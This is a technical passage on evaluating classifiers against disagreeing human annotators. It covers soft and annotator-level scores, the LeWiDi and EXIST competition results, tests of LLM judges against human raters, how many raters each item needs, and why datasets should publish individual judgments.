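Precision and recall work similarly, and *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) had already defined them this way. Over the ten invented tweets, the actual shares of "offensive" add up to 4.6. Model C's predicted shares add up to 3, and all of that total overlaps with the actual shares. Its soft precision is therefore 1, its soft recall is 3/4.6 = 0.65, and its soft F1 is 0.79. Model V's soft F1 is 0.98.

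The two models have soft accuracies of 84 and 98 percent, which are also the percentages of individual labels they predict correctly in Table 1, where B1 and B2 always dissent together. When a model's label shares are calculated from its predicted votes, soft accuracy is the percentage of individual labels it would get right if it assigned those votes to people as well as possible. Soft accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the annotator-level score, and a model that assigns votes to the wrong people will score below it.

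### Shares and decisions

Kang and Mussmann object that soft scores measure whether a model's predicted shares match people's, not whether it makes good decisions. Suppose a platform hides every tweet that at least 40 percent of people find offensive. For tweet 7, a model that predicts 39 percent is almost exactly right about the share but wrongly leaves the tweet up, while a model that predicts 80 percent is far off but correctly hides it.

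Kang and Mussmann propose scoring a model's decisions and penalizing a mistake less when the annotators' vote was closer. For yes-or-no labels, the penalty is the absolute value of ln((yes + 1)/(no + 1)), where "yes" and "no" are the vote counts. With five annotators, the penalty is 1.79 for a unanimous vote, 0.92 for a four-to-one split and 0.29 for a three-to-two split. The normalized excess cost is the total penalty for a model's mistakes divided by the total penalty for getting every item wrong.

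In the experiments, mistakes were concentrated on items that annotators disagreed about. A simple classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3 percent but an excess cost of only 1.8 percent. For photographs of injured turkeys, the figures were 6.7 and 4.2 percent. However, the new score ranked methods in nearly the same order as the ordinary error rate, with a rank correlation between 0.95 and 0.98.

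This method answers the objection only for decisions by majority vote. It still treats the majority's decision as correct, and uses the individual votes only to determine how much a wrong decision counts. Model C therefore has an excess cost of zero in both invented tables. Model V's is 2.4 percent, because its predicted votes give the wrong majority on tweet 7. These figures would not help a platform that wanted to protect B1 and B2.

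Excess cost can also make a useless filter look good. One of the training methods that Kang and Mussmann tried ended up giving nearly every comment the same label, and its excess cost on the toxicity data was 97 percent. A filter that gave the opposite label every time, and so never removed anything, would have an excess cost of about 3 percent, close to the 3.3 percent of the weakest of their three ordinary classifiers. This happens because toxic comments are rare and people often disagree about them, so missing them adds little to the excess cost.

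Kang and Mussmann recognize a related danger. Some items may look ambiguous because they affect marginalized groups with few members among the annotators, and calling mistakes on these items "low-cost" could excuse poor performance. They recommend using a diverse panel and checking whether low agreement is associated with particular groups.

### Scoring predictions for each person

In annotator-level evaluation, each test case is a pair of an item and a person. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *PERSEVAL*, a framework for testing perspective-aware models, define four scores:

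- The global score pools all the pairs.
- The user-level score is calculated for each person and then averaged, so somebody who labeled 20 items counts as much as somebody who labeled 2,000.
- The text-level score is calculated for each item and then averaged.
- The trait-level score is calculated for each group, such as men and women, and then averaged over the groups.

The table shows soft and annotator-level scores for models C and V. As before, the dissenters in Table 2 change from tweet to tweet. The F1 scores are for the label "offensive".

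| Score | C, Table 1 | V, Table 1 | C, Table 2 | V, Table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Manhattan distance (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Individual labels predicted correctly | 84% | 98% | 84% | 78% |
| Global F1 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| User-level F1 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| F1 for the A group | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| F1 for the B group | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

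The shares are the same in both tables, so model V scores much better on Manhattan distance in both. But in Table 2 it is worse at predicting individuals, because it predicts nearly the right number of dissents but assigns most of them to the wrong people. No other soft score would reveal this, so soft scores can't replace annotator-level scores for a model that is supposed to represent particular people or groups.

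Soft scores are still the right choice if a model is only supposed to show how divided people are. They also work for datasets that don't identify annotators, and for models that predict shares directly.

Researchers should report each group's F1 as well as the trait-level average, which is 0.80 for model C in Table 1. Text-level F1 is zero divided by zero on tweets 4 to 6, because no annotator labels them "offensive" and neither model predicts that label. Software often counts this as zero, which penalizes a model for correct predictions.

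### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Three competitions called Learning with Disagreements have tried out these scores:

| Year | Data | Main scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Six datasets of text and images | F1 and cross-entropy | Very few teams took part |
| 2023 | Hate speech, sexism, abuse of chatbots, offensive tweets | Cross-entropy, with F1 for information | Duxy |
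| 2025 | Sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, inference | Distance between shares, and errors on individual labels | Opt-ICL on both |

More than 100 research groups downloaded the 2021 data, but hardly any submitted results. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect the organizers' own baselines were too hard to beat. Only one of the six tasks, judging humor, was subjective. The 2023 competition used only subjective tasks and much weaker baselines, and 30 teams submitted predictions.

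Hard and soft rankings were broadly similar in 2023, but some systems ranked very differently on the two. On a dataset of Arabic tweets labeled for sexism by a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, the team Lon-eå shared first place on F1, the hard score, with 84.8 percent. It shared 14th place on cross-entropy, the soft score, with 0.666, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would have scored by predicting an even split for every tweet. The team had used an unusual function to turn the model's output into shares, and it worked badly on most of the data.

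Disagreement among annotators explains much of the difference between the F1 and cross-entropy rankings. Leonardelli and colleagues found that the two measures correlated only weakly on the most divided items, where the best systems' single answers were wrong 46 percent of the time. They conclude that cross-entropy is more appropriate for subjective tasks. That conclusion is reasonable, but the difference between the rankings doesn't by itself show which one is better.

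The 2023 scores also show why cross-entropy is hard to compare across datasets. The winner scored 0.185 on abuse of chatbots and 0.472 on the tweets about Covid-19, the election and Black Lives Matter. Annotators were unanimous on 86 percent of the chatbot conversations but on fewer than half of the tweets. Because they disagreed so often on the tweets, even a perfect model would score about 0.33 there.

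The organizers of the 2025 competition therefore replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance. They also scored each system on both soft labels, which describe a population's judgments, and annotator-level predictions, which describe how particular people interpret an item, because they regard the two as complementary. For labels without an order, the annotator-level score was the share of wrong predictions. For ratings, it was the size of the error divided by the length of the scale. If someone rates a reply's sarcasm as 1 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the system predicts 3, the error is 2/5 = 0.4.

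Overall, the same four teams came first to fourth in both rankings. This is partly because the top three calculated their shares from their predictions for individuals. But the results on the irony data, where 506 people judged short online exchanges, show that the two scores can come apart:

| System | Manhattan distance | Wrong individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| BoN Appetite | 0.466 | 41.4% |
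| Most common answer | 0.518 | 31.6% |
| NLP-ResTeam | 0.551 | 32.6% |

BoN Appetite predicted the shares better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but was much worse than the baseline at predicting individuals. It also beat NLP-ResTeam on shares and lost to it on individuals. This is the same kind of reversal as with models C and V, but on real data. The baseline is hard to beat on individual labels because most people don't find most of the replies ironic, so a system that always gives the common answer scores well on error rate, as it would on accuracy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports that only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline.

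### Hard and soft rankings of sexism detectors

EXIST, an annual competition on detecting sexism in social media, offers a larger comparison. In *Overview of EXIST 2025*, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) report results for 873 entries from 114 teams. The most popular task was to decide whether a tweet is sexist. Six annotators labeled each tweet. For the hard ranking, the organizers used the label that more than three annotators chose and removed tweets with a tie. For the soft ranking, they used the ICM-Soft measure, which gives more weight to predicting unusual levels of agreement.

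GrootWatch_1 came first in the soft ranking but 16th in the hard ranking. UMUTeam_2 was 11th in the hard ranking but 41st in the soft one. These figures exaggerate the differences, since 87 teams entered the hard competition and only 30 the soft one. Mario_1, which won the hard ranking, has no soft score.

Among the 62 entries that appear in both leaderboards, the rank correlation is 0.83, so a system that does well on one score usually does well on the other. Among the 20 of these with the best soft scores, the correlation is only 0.55. Correlations usually fall when only the top of a list is compared, but competitions pick their winners from the top. The ranks in the table below count only the 62 entries.

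| Entry | Soft rank | Hard rank | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrootWatch_1 | 1 | 5 | 0.889 |
| BERT-Simpson_1 | 8 | 1 | 1.087 |
| UMUTeam_2 | 38 | 2 | 0.812 |
| Cyberpuffs_1 | 53 | 56 | 0.495 |

By cross-entropy, shown in the last column, UMUTeam_2 predicted the shares better than GrootWatch_1, the winner by ICM-Soft. UMUTeam_2's low soft rank therefore depends on which soft measure the organizers chose, and is not good evidence that the system was good at majority labels and bad at disagreement.

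Cyberpuffs_1 has the lowest cross-entropy, although it did badly in both rankings. Its score is lower than the 0.547 that Plaza and colleagues give for the annotators' own shares. That can't happen if a system's shares add up to one, because no prediction can then score lower than the annotators' shares themselves. Either the submitted shares added up to more than one or the script calculated something else. A scoring script should check for such errors before anyone interprets the results.

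The 2026 edition moved from tweets to memes and TikTok videos. Plaza and Carrillo-De-Albornoz (2025) announced in *EXIST 2026* that it would also include heart rate, brain activity and eye movements recorded while people looked at possibly sexist material. One of the participating teams, Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026), built a system for both memes and videos. Such recordings could help show whether people who chose the same label reacted in the same way, but they are not judgments, since a fast heart rate doesn't show whether a person considers a meme sexist.

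### Testing on people the model has not seen

Every annotator in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements test data also appeared in the training data, but a deployed system usually serves people who never labeled anything. Lo and colleagues therefore test the model on users who supplied none of the training labels. They also normally keep the test texts out of the training data, so the model can't learn from other people's labels for the same text.

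A model can be given either a test user's traits, such as age and nationality, or the user's ID number. An ID number doesn't help if the user wasn't in the training data, so in that case the model also gets a few of the user's own labels, which Lo and colleagues call adaptation. They tested both kinds of information with RoBERTa on five datasets. The table gives the global F1 scores.

| Dataset | People | Text only | Traits | Traits and a few labels | ID and a few labels |
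|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (EPIC) | 74 | .555 | .542 | .550 | .534 |
| Abusive tweets about Brexit | 6 | .567 | .558 | .544 | .512 |
| Hate speech (MHS) | 7,912 | .688 | .691 | .689 | .692 |
| Offensive tweets (MD-Agreement) | 819 | .665 | – | – | .665 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 123 | .340 | .400 | .420 | .434 |

Information about users clearly helped only on chatbot safety, where ID numbers and a few labels raised F1 from .340 to .434. On irony, adding users' traits lowered F1 from .555 to .542, and on hate speech and offensive tweets, no user information made much difference. In this test, a model that ignored who the user was did about as well on most datasets as one designed to represent different people.

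Even the gain on chatbot safety may have less to do with perspectives than it seems. That dataset has only 350 conversations, each judged by all 123 people. When Lo and colleagues let the model train on other people's labels for the test conversations, the text-only version's score rose from .340 to .440, and adding annotators' ID numbers raised it only to .456. Training on other people's labels for a conversation helped about as much as having information about the annotator, and once the model had those labels, the annotator's identity added little.

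The Brexit result is weak evidence for a different reason. The dataset has six annotators in two groups, and the user-level and group-level scores are identical in every setting, as one would expect if the test set contained one person from each group. The large drop from .567 to .512 could therefore reflect the habits of two people.

Lo and colleagues also tested two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, without training them. Showing Llama five of a user's earlier labels raised F1 from .529 to .546 on irony and from .290 to .355 on chatbot safety, but lowered it from .502 to .330 on the Brexit tweets. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The more lasting contribution is separating annotators from users, because without that separation a model can score well by memorizing the habits of people it will never serve.

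### Comparing a model with individual annotators

None of these scores indicates how good is good enough. People also disagree with each other, so a model that predicts 70 percent of individual labels may be better or worse than another person would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this by comparing a model directly with each annotator. Their question is whether a language model can replace a human annotator, and the test works as follows:

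1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the model's figure is higher than the person's, after subtracting a small allowance from the person's because human labels cost more.
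5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. Calderon and colleagues applied it to six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

The test uses individual labels, but it rewards agreement with the group. Suppose a sixth person who judges like the A group joins the panel in Table 1. Ignoring chance, model C then ties with each of the four A annotators and beats B1 and B2, so it passes easily. Now replace model C with an exact copy of B1. Whenever the test sets an A annotator aside, that person agrees with three of the remaining five people on each disputed tweet, while the copy agrees with only two. The copy wins against only two of the six annotators, and only because of the allowance, so it fails.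 The test therefore rejects an exact copy of a real annotator if that annotator belongs to the minority. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version that respects minority opinions.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, has the same limitation, but it doesn't require the same people to label all the items. The original does, and that is rare in crowdsourcing. The newer test repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10 percent. In trials with 18 language models on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt.

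This procedure doesn't use the annotators' identities, so it would give a model the same result on Table 1 as on Table 2. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass without aligning with a smaller group of annotators. They suggest running the test separately within each group when the aim is to represent different perspectives. Each group then needs at least three labels per item, so B1 and B2 alone would be too few.

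## How many people must judge each test item

Keeping every individual label is of limited use if each item has only three. Three raters are a small sample of the people whose views a test should represent, and a different three might have voted the other way.

### Chance in small panels

Suppose 40 percent of a population would call a tweet offensive, so the population's majority label is "not offensive". A panel of three random raters will still produce an "offensive" majority 35 percent of the time. That error rate falls to 32 percent with five raters, 25 percent with eleven, and about 2 percent with 101. Even a large panel is unreliable when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 49 percent of people find a tweet offensive, 101 raters will get the majority label wrong about 42 percent of the time.

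Soft labels also vary by chance. If K random raters judge an item, the share who choose a given label has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the share in the population who would choose it. The standard error is roughly how far the panel's share typically falls from the population's. When p is 40 percent, it is about 0.22 with five raters, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred, the number of raters per item in ChaosNLI. Halving the error takes four times as many raters.

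With a small panel, a soft score can even rank the wrong model higher. Suppose each tweet in a test set offends 10 percent of people. One model correctly predicts 10 percent for each tweet, and another predicts that nobody will object. With five raters, nobody objects to 59 percent of the tweets, so the second model scores perfectly on those. Its average Manhattan distance is 0.20, which is better than the correct model's 0.24. With ten raters, the correct model's distance falls to 0.14, while the other model's stays at 0.20.

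Squared error doesn't have this problem, because random variation in the votes adds the same amount to every model's average error. With enough items, cross-entropy also gives the best average score to a model that predicts the true share, even with one rater per item. So the number of raters a test needs depends on how researchers score it.

### Many items or many raters

A budget of 1,000 judgments could pay for one rater on each of 1,000 items or for 20 raters on each of 50. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50. The study they describe, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulated data to find the better division:

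1. Fit a statistical distribution to a real dataset, to describe how opinion varies from item to item.
2. Draw N items from it, each with its own true share of people for every answer.
3. Draw K human answers to each item from those shares.
4. Draw K answers from model A using the same shares, so that A imitates the population perfectly.
5. Draw K answers from model B after adding noise to the shares. In the main results, B's shares are 70 percent true and 30 percent random. If 60 percent of people find a comment toxic and the random share is 10 percent, B answers "toxic" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.
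6. Score both models against the human answers and record the difference. Do this 1,000 times, and compare the results with those for two equally good models. The test is large enough if the p-value, the chance of such a difference between equally good models, is at most 0.05.

The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgments, with 1 to 500 raters per item. They used four scores: accuracy on majority labels, Manhattan distance, KL divergence, and "wins", the number of items on which one model's shares are closer to the human shares than the other's. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

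| Data | Accuracy | Manhattan distance | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
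| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

For every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough on at least one score. Manhattan distance required the fewest judgments, always with far more than ten raters per item. Accuracy usually worked best with one or two raters per item, because extra votes often leave an item's majority label unchanged, while a new item always adds information.

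A benchmark built directly from these numbers could have too few items. A thousand judgments with 120 raters per item cover only eight comments, and the last cell of the table describes 500 people judging a single tweet. Such small tests work in the simulation because model B has the same kind of noise on every item. A real model may handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments are too few to reveal that.

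The models in the simulation also answer each item K times, so a larger K makes the measurements of both models and people more precise. Real models can often output the share for each answer directly, or answer many times at little cost. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator doesn't cover models that output soft labels. Some of the benefit of a large K may therefore come from measuring the models more precisely, which doesn't require more raters.

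One of their figures also complicates the advice to use more raters. It divides 2,500 judgments on simulated toxic comments in different ways and reports how often the better model got the better score:

| Raters per item | Items | Accuracy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
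| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

On Manhattan distance, one rater for each of 2,500 items did almost as well as 250 raters for each of ten items. The divisions in between did worse, including the common choice of five raters per item. On accuracy, results got steadily worse as the number of items fell, probably in part because two models often tie when there are only a few items.

Korn and Welty conclude that three to five raters per item are often too few and reliable results often take more than ten. That is reasonable advice for measuring how opinion divides on each item. They too recommend more items over more raters for measuring accuracy on majority labels.

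### Why another study asked for more judgments

In earlier simulations, much the same team reached a less encouraging conclusion, that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*). They treated judgments as ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A again imitated the population, while model B's average rating for each item was off by a random amount up to a fixed limit.

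The table shows how many judgments it took to tell the two models apart by mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating and the human mean. The second column gives the actual size of each dataset, measured as items times raters. For the offensive tweets, it covers only the test set.

| Data | Judgments available | Needed, B off by up to 0.05 | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
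| Toxic comments | 538,100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Offensive tweets (MD-Agreement) | 15,285 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Hate speech about Brexit | 6,720 | not reached | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Sexism in Arabic tweets | 2,892 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

In the first two of these conditions, the best division for all four datasets was 100 raters per item. With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 raters per item for mean absolute error to separate the models.

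They conclude that existing datasets have too few responses per item. The figures support this for the last three datasets, but not for the toxic comments, which have more than 50 times the largest number of judgments needed in that row. Each comment has only five judgments, but the table gives only the most efficient way to divide judgments among comments. It doesn't show that having fewer per comment would fail with so much data.

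In both studies, scores based on distance benefit from more than ten raters per item. The totals differ mainly because the 1,000 judgments in *Forest vs Tree* are for the most sensitive score and a model with 30 percent noise, whereas Homan and colleagues also tried to detect much smaller errors. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference half as large takes four times the data. For the toxic comments, halving B's error raised the requirement fivefold, from 2,000 to 10,000. A thousand judgments may be enough to separate a good model from a clearly worse one, but probably not to separate two models with similar scores at the top of a leaderboard.

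### When the same people judge many items

Both simulations treat each judgment as if it came from a new person. Real raters usually judge many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Suppose the rate at which people call tweets offensive varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the same five people judge every tweet, their average rate will typically differ from the population's by 15/√5, or about 7 points, and adding more tweets won't reduce that error.

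*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that adding items does not fix a problem caused by disagreement among raters. It recommends generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. Researchers first run a small study to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from models, items, raters and their combinations. They then calculate how many items and raters they need to reduce the error to an acceptable level. Comparing two models on the same labels removes some but not all of the raters' influence, because one model may suit strict raters better than the other does.

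In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by repeatedly sampling from real ratings. In one version they sampled each conversation's ratings separately, as the earlier studies had in effect done. In the other they sampled raters and kept each rater's answers together. They then compared a model that matched the raters with one that had 20 percent of its answers changed at random.

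On the chatbot safety data, sampling whole people, with each person's judgments kept together, raised the number of judgments needed for F1 from 5,000 to 50,000. Accuracy had needed 25,000, but now 50,000 were not enough. The average difference between shares went from needing 1,000 to needing only 2,500. In the toxicity data, where the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number needed for accuracy from 1,000 to 5,000. The budgets in the earlier simulations are therefore probably too low for real panels.

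### Two ways to spread the work

DICES and Measuring Hate Speech, two datasets often used to study disagreement, have nearly opposite designs:

| | DICES | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 conversations | 39,565 comments |
| Raters | 123 | 7,912 |
| Labels per item | 123 | about 3.4 |
| Labels per rater | 350 | about 17 |
| Standard error of a 40 percent share | 0.04 | 0.27 |

In DICES, every rater judged every conversation. This gives each conversation a fairly precise soft label and lets researchers check whether the same people keep dissenting together. Researchers can also compare groups on a single conversation, but they can detect only large differences. With about 60 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so a gap below roughly 18 points could easily be chance.

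Averaging over all 350 conversations gives a more precise comparison, but the result still depends on which 123 people took part. If raters' overall strictness again varies by 15 points, two groups of 60 could differ by 5 points only because of who was recruited. Finer divisions soon leave very few people in each group, since two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, with about four raters in each. The small number of conversations also limits what DICES can show about how a model handles other topics.

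Measuring Hate Speech covers far more content and people. Its thousands of raters make it better for estimating how groups differ on average, as long as the groups judged similar comments. But it can rarely show how a group sees a particular comment. If a group makes up 10 percent of the raters, three random raters will include nobody from that group 73 percent of the time.

Patterns among individuals are also hard to find. If comments were assigned at random, only about one pair of raters in 140 would share a comment. Two people who always dissent together, like B1 and B2 in the first invented table, would almost certainly never rate the same comment. Researchers would have to know the groups in advance or infer them with a statistical model.

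Annotator-level evaluation also needs enough labels from each person. If a model predicts 70 percent of someone's labels correctly, the standard error is 11 points with 17 test labels and about 2 points with 350. For this reason, Lowmanstone and colleagues gave more weight to people with more test labels when comparing errors across annotators.

Sparse data are less of a problem when the question is only whether an AI judge could replace a typical rater. In 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, different people had judged different items. In their simulations, the test gave similar results whether each person had labeled one item or all of them. With six human labels per item, it correctly accepted a better-than-human judge 88 percent of the time with 100 items and 98 percent with 200, while accepting worse judges less than 5 percent of the time. With fewer labels per item,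 the test needs more items.

So 600 judgments can be enough for that decision, but only if people agree to some extent. A model that answered at random began to pass when Krippendorff's alpha among humans fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. DICES is right at that minimum. None of the language models passed on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

### The objection from cost

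If each judgment costs ten cents, hiring five raters for each of 1,000 items costs $500, and hiring a hundred costs $10,000. If the raters are doctors paid $5 per judgment, hiring a hundred per item costs $500,000. Many dataset makers can't afford that, and those who can might prefer to spend the money on more items.

Some evidence supports them. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to test how well a few panel members' votes predict the rest. The second additional vote on an item helped less than half as much as the first. With a fixed budget, spreading votes across items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 conditions, significantly in 14. But the study aimed to predict votes across as many items as possible. Someone who wants to measure disagreement on particular items may do better with more raters on each, and the paper warns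 against treating its result as a universal rule.

A dataset can also combine the two designs. With 10,000 judgments, enough for ten raters on each of 1,000 items, its makers could instead have five raters judge every item and another 50 judge each of 100 of those items. Researchers could then use the full set to test models on varied content and the smaller set to estimate how opinion divides, with a standard error of about 0.07 for a 40 percent share. If the same people judged all 100 items in the smaller set, researchers could also look for groups of raters who dissent together.

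AI could also fill in the missing judgments. *Marformer* (2026) describes a model that uses the few human ratings available and a language model's complete set of ratings to predict how people would have rated a conversation. After training on 50 items, it predicted hidden human ratings slightly better than a Bayesian statistical model, with a log-loss of 1.12 against 1.20 (lower is better). Such predictions could help researchers decide where to collect more labels. They are risky as test labels, because a model that makes the same errors as the predictor would have those errors marked as correct.

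*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a safer method, which uses a random sample of human labels to correct for an AI judge's bias. It recommends the method only when people would largely agree with each other, and with at least 30 human labels for each condition. Otherwise, it recommends labeling everything by hand or using a trusted automatic measure. AI judges therefore save the least human work on the subjective tasks for which Basile wanted individual judgments.

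## Publishing every individual judgment

Dataset makers who collect five judgments per item but publish only the majority label withhold most of the data they paid for. Basile's second proposition is that anyone who publishes a manually annotated language resource should include every annotation. His reasons were practical, since he could calculate the polarization index and train hate speech classifiers on the views of two groups only because he had the individual labels.

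The best argument for publishing every judgment is that users can merge the judgments themselves but can't recover them from a merged label. Anyone with the five votes on a tweet can work out the majority label, apply a lower threshold, or weight the annotators by their estimated error rates. Users who want a single label therefore lose nothing, and the dataset's makers don't have to guess what other users will need.

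An adjudicator's rulings are an exception, because no formula can derive them from the votes. If two annotators disagree about a medical answer and a doctor decides the case, a full release needs all three judgments and a note of which one is the doctor's.

The proposition covers every manually annotated resource, whereas Basile's third proposition concerns only highly subjective phenomena. Wang and colleagues think a single label is appropriate when guidelines prescribe one interpretation, and counterproductive when the aim is to capture diverse judgments. That rule is sensible for choosing test labels, but it doesn't justify withholding the individual judgments. If one annotator has misread a guideline, the individual labels will show the repeated mistake, and users can correct for it.

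### Four levels of detail

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels at which dataset makers release annotations. The table shows each level for tweet 7 from the first invented table, where annotators B1 and B2 always dissent together.

| What the makers publish | Tweet 7 | What users can find out |
|---|---|---|
| One label | N | Whether a model's answer matches the label |
| Label shares | O 0.4, N 0.6 | Which tweets divide people, and whether a model predicts how much |
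| Anonymous individual labels | A1 N, A2 N, A3 N, B1 O, B2 O | Whether the same people keep dissenting, and how well a model predicts each of them |
| Individual labels with information about annotators | The same, plus each person's background | What the dissenters have in common, and how the result would change with a different panel |

Most datasets include only a single merged label for each item. The Gab Hate Corpus, the hate speech data with 18 annotators, includes anonymous individual labels. The sentiment data with 1,481 annotators also includes details about the annotators, such as race, gender and political affiliation.

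Individual labels are useful only if each annotator has a stable identifier. If a file lists "N, N, N, O, O" for tweet 7 without showing who cast each vote, users learn no more from it than from the vote count.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset makers release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether and how to merge them. They also recommend that makers explain how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned items to them, and that they share information about annotators' social backgrounds when they can do so responsibly. That condition matters because most objections to release concern background information.

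### Weak and strong perspectivism

Publishing individual judgments also matters to people who disagree about how to use them. Strong perspectivists need the separate labels for training or testing, while weak perspectivists may merge them into one. Basile and colleagues count even a meeting as weakly perspectivist if all the experts can give their views before the group settles on a position.

A weakly perspectivist team can still learn something from the votes. Basile and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. None of them agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images, so the majority labels did not closely match any one radiologist's judgments. A hospital may still want the majority labels if they are more accurate than any one doctor. If the team publishes all 13 sets of labels, other researchers can check the majority labels against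 them and train or test models on the separate judgments, even if the team has no such use for them.

A group that included Basile turned his proposal into a public appeal, the Perspectivist Data Manifesto. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, list its three requests to readers: not to publish annotated language resources solely with merged labels, to promote perspectivist methods to colleagues and in the footnotes of their papers, and to send in links to relevant papers and datasets. After about six months of appeals in 2022 and a search through two competitions and a workshop, the group had only 40 publications to consider.

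### Documenting the people and the process

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) offers a questionnaire for dataset makers who use crowdsourcing. It covers five stages of the work, and the table paraphrases some of its questions.

| Stage | Questions for the makers |
|---|---|
| Task | Which parts of it are subjective? What exact instructions did annotators receive? Did they know the risks? |
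| Annotators | Which perspectives did you seek out or screen out, and how? Does the pool include the communities that a model might affect? |
| Platform | How much did you pay? How could annotators contact you? |
| Analysis | How did you judge quality? How do individual answers relate to the final labels? |
| Release | Can annotators withdraw their data? Will you limit how people use it? What could make the labels out of date? |

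Díaz and colleagues fill in the questionnaire for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. Each batch contains five quality checks: one question that tells annotators which answer to give, two repeated tweets, and two tweets the team has already judged clearly harmless or clearly offensive. The team discards a batch if the annotator fails two or more checks, which removes 12 percent of the data.

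In this example, an attentive, consistent annotator who disagrees with the team about both prejudged tweets fails two checks, and their whole batch is excluded. This will rarely happen to careful annotators if the team has chosen those tweets well. But if one of the tweets contains a slur that some people use among friends, the check may remove the annotators who know about that use. Users need to see the rule and the prejudged tweets to tell which of these happened.

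Basile and colleagues suggest recording several other details, including the annotators' profession and experience, how long the work took, and a measure of agreement corrected for chance. They also suggest asking annotators how confident they are in each answer. These details are easy to record during the project but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### What a usable file contains

The simplest format has one row for each judgment. The rows below are invented, with k38 standing for A1 and q52 for B1.

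| Item | Annotator | Label | Confidence (1–6) | Attempt | Guidelines | Month | Passed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t7 | k38 | N | 5 | 1 | v2 | 2026-03 | yes |
| t7 | q52 | O | 6 | 1 | v2 | 2026-03 | yes |
| t7 | q52 | O | 6 | 2 | v2 | 2026-05 | yes |
| t8 | q52 | O | 4 | 1 | v2 | 2026-03 | yes |
| t8 | d07 | skipped | – | 1 | v2 | 2026-03 | yes |
| t9 | x91 | N | 6 | 1 | v2 | 2026-03 | no |

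Annotator q52 judged tweet 7 twice and gave the same answer, which is some evidence against carelessness. "Skipped" means that the annotator saw the tweet and declined to answer, rather than never having seen it. The last row comes from a batch that failed the quality checks. Marking such rows instead of deleting them lets users apply a different standard.

A second file should hold whatever the dataset's makers disclose about each annotator, under the same identifiers, so that they can restrict access to it without withholding the labels. The release also needs every version of the guidelines, the text of the items or a lawful way to obtain it, a description of how items were assigned to annotators, and the script that produced any merged labels. The assignment matters because a simple comparison between groups would be misleading if one group had judged nastier tweets.

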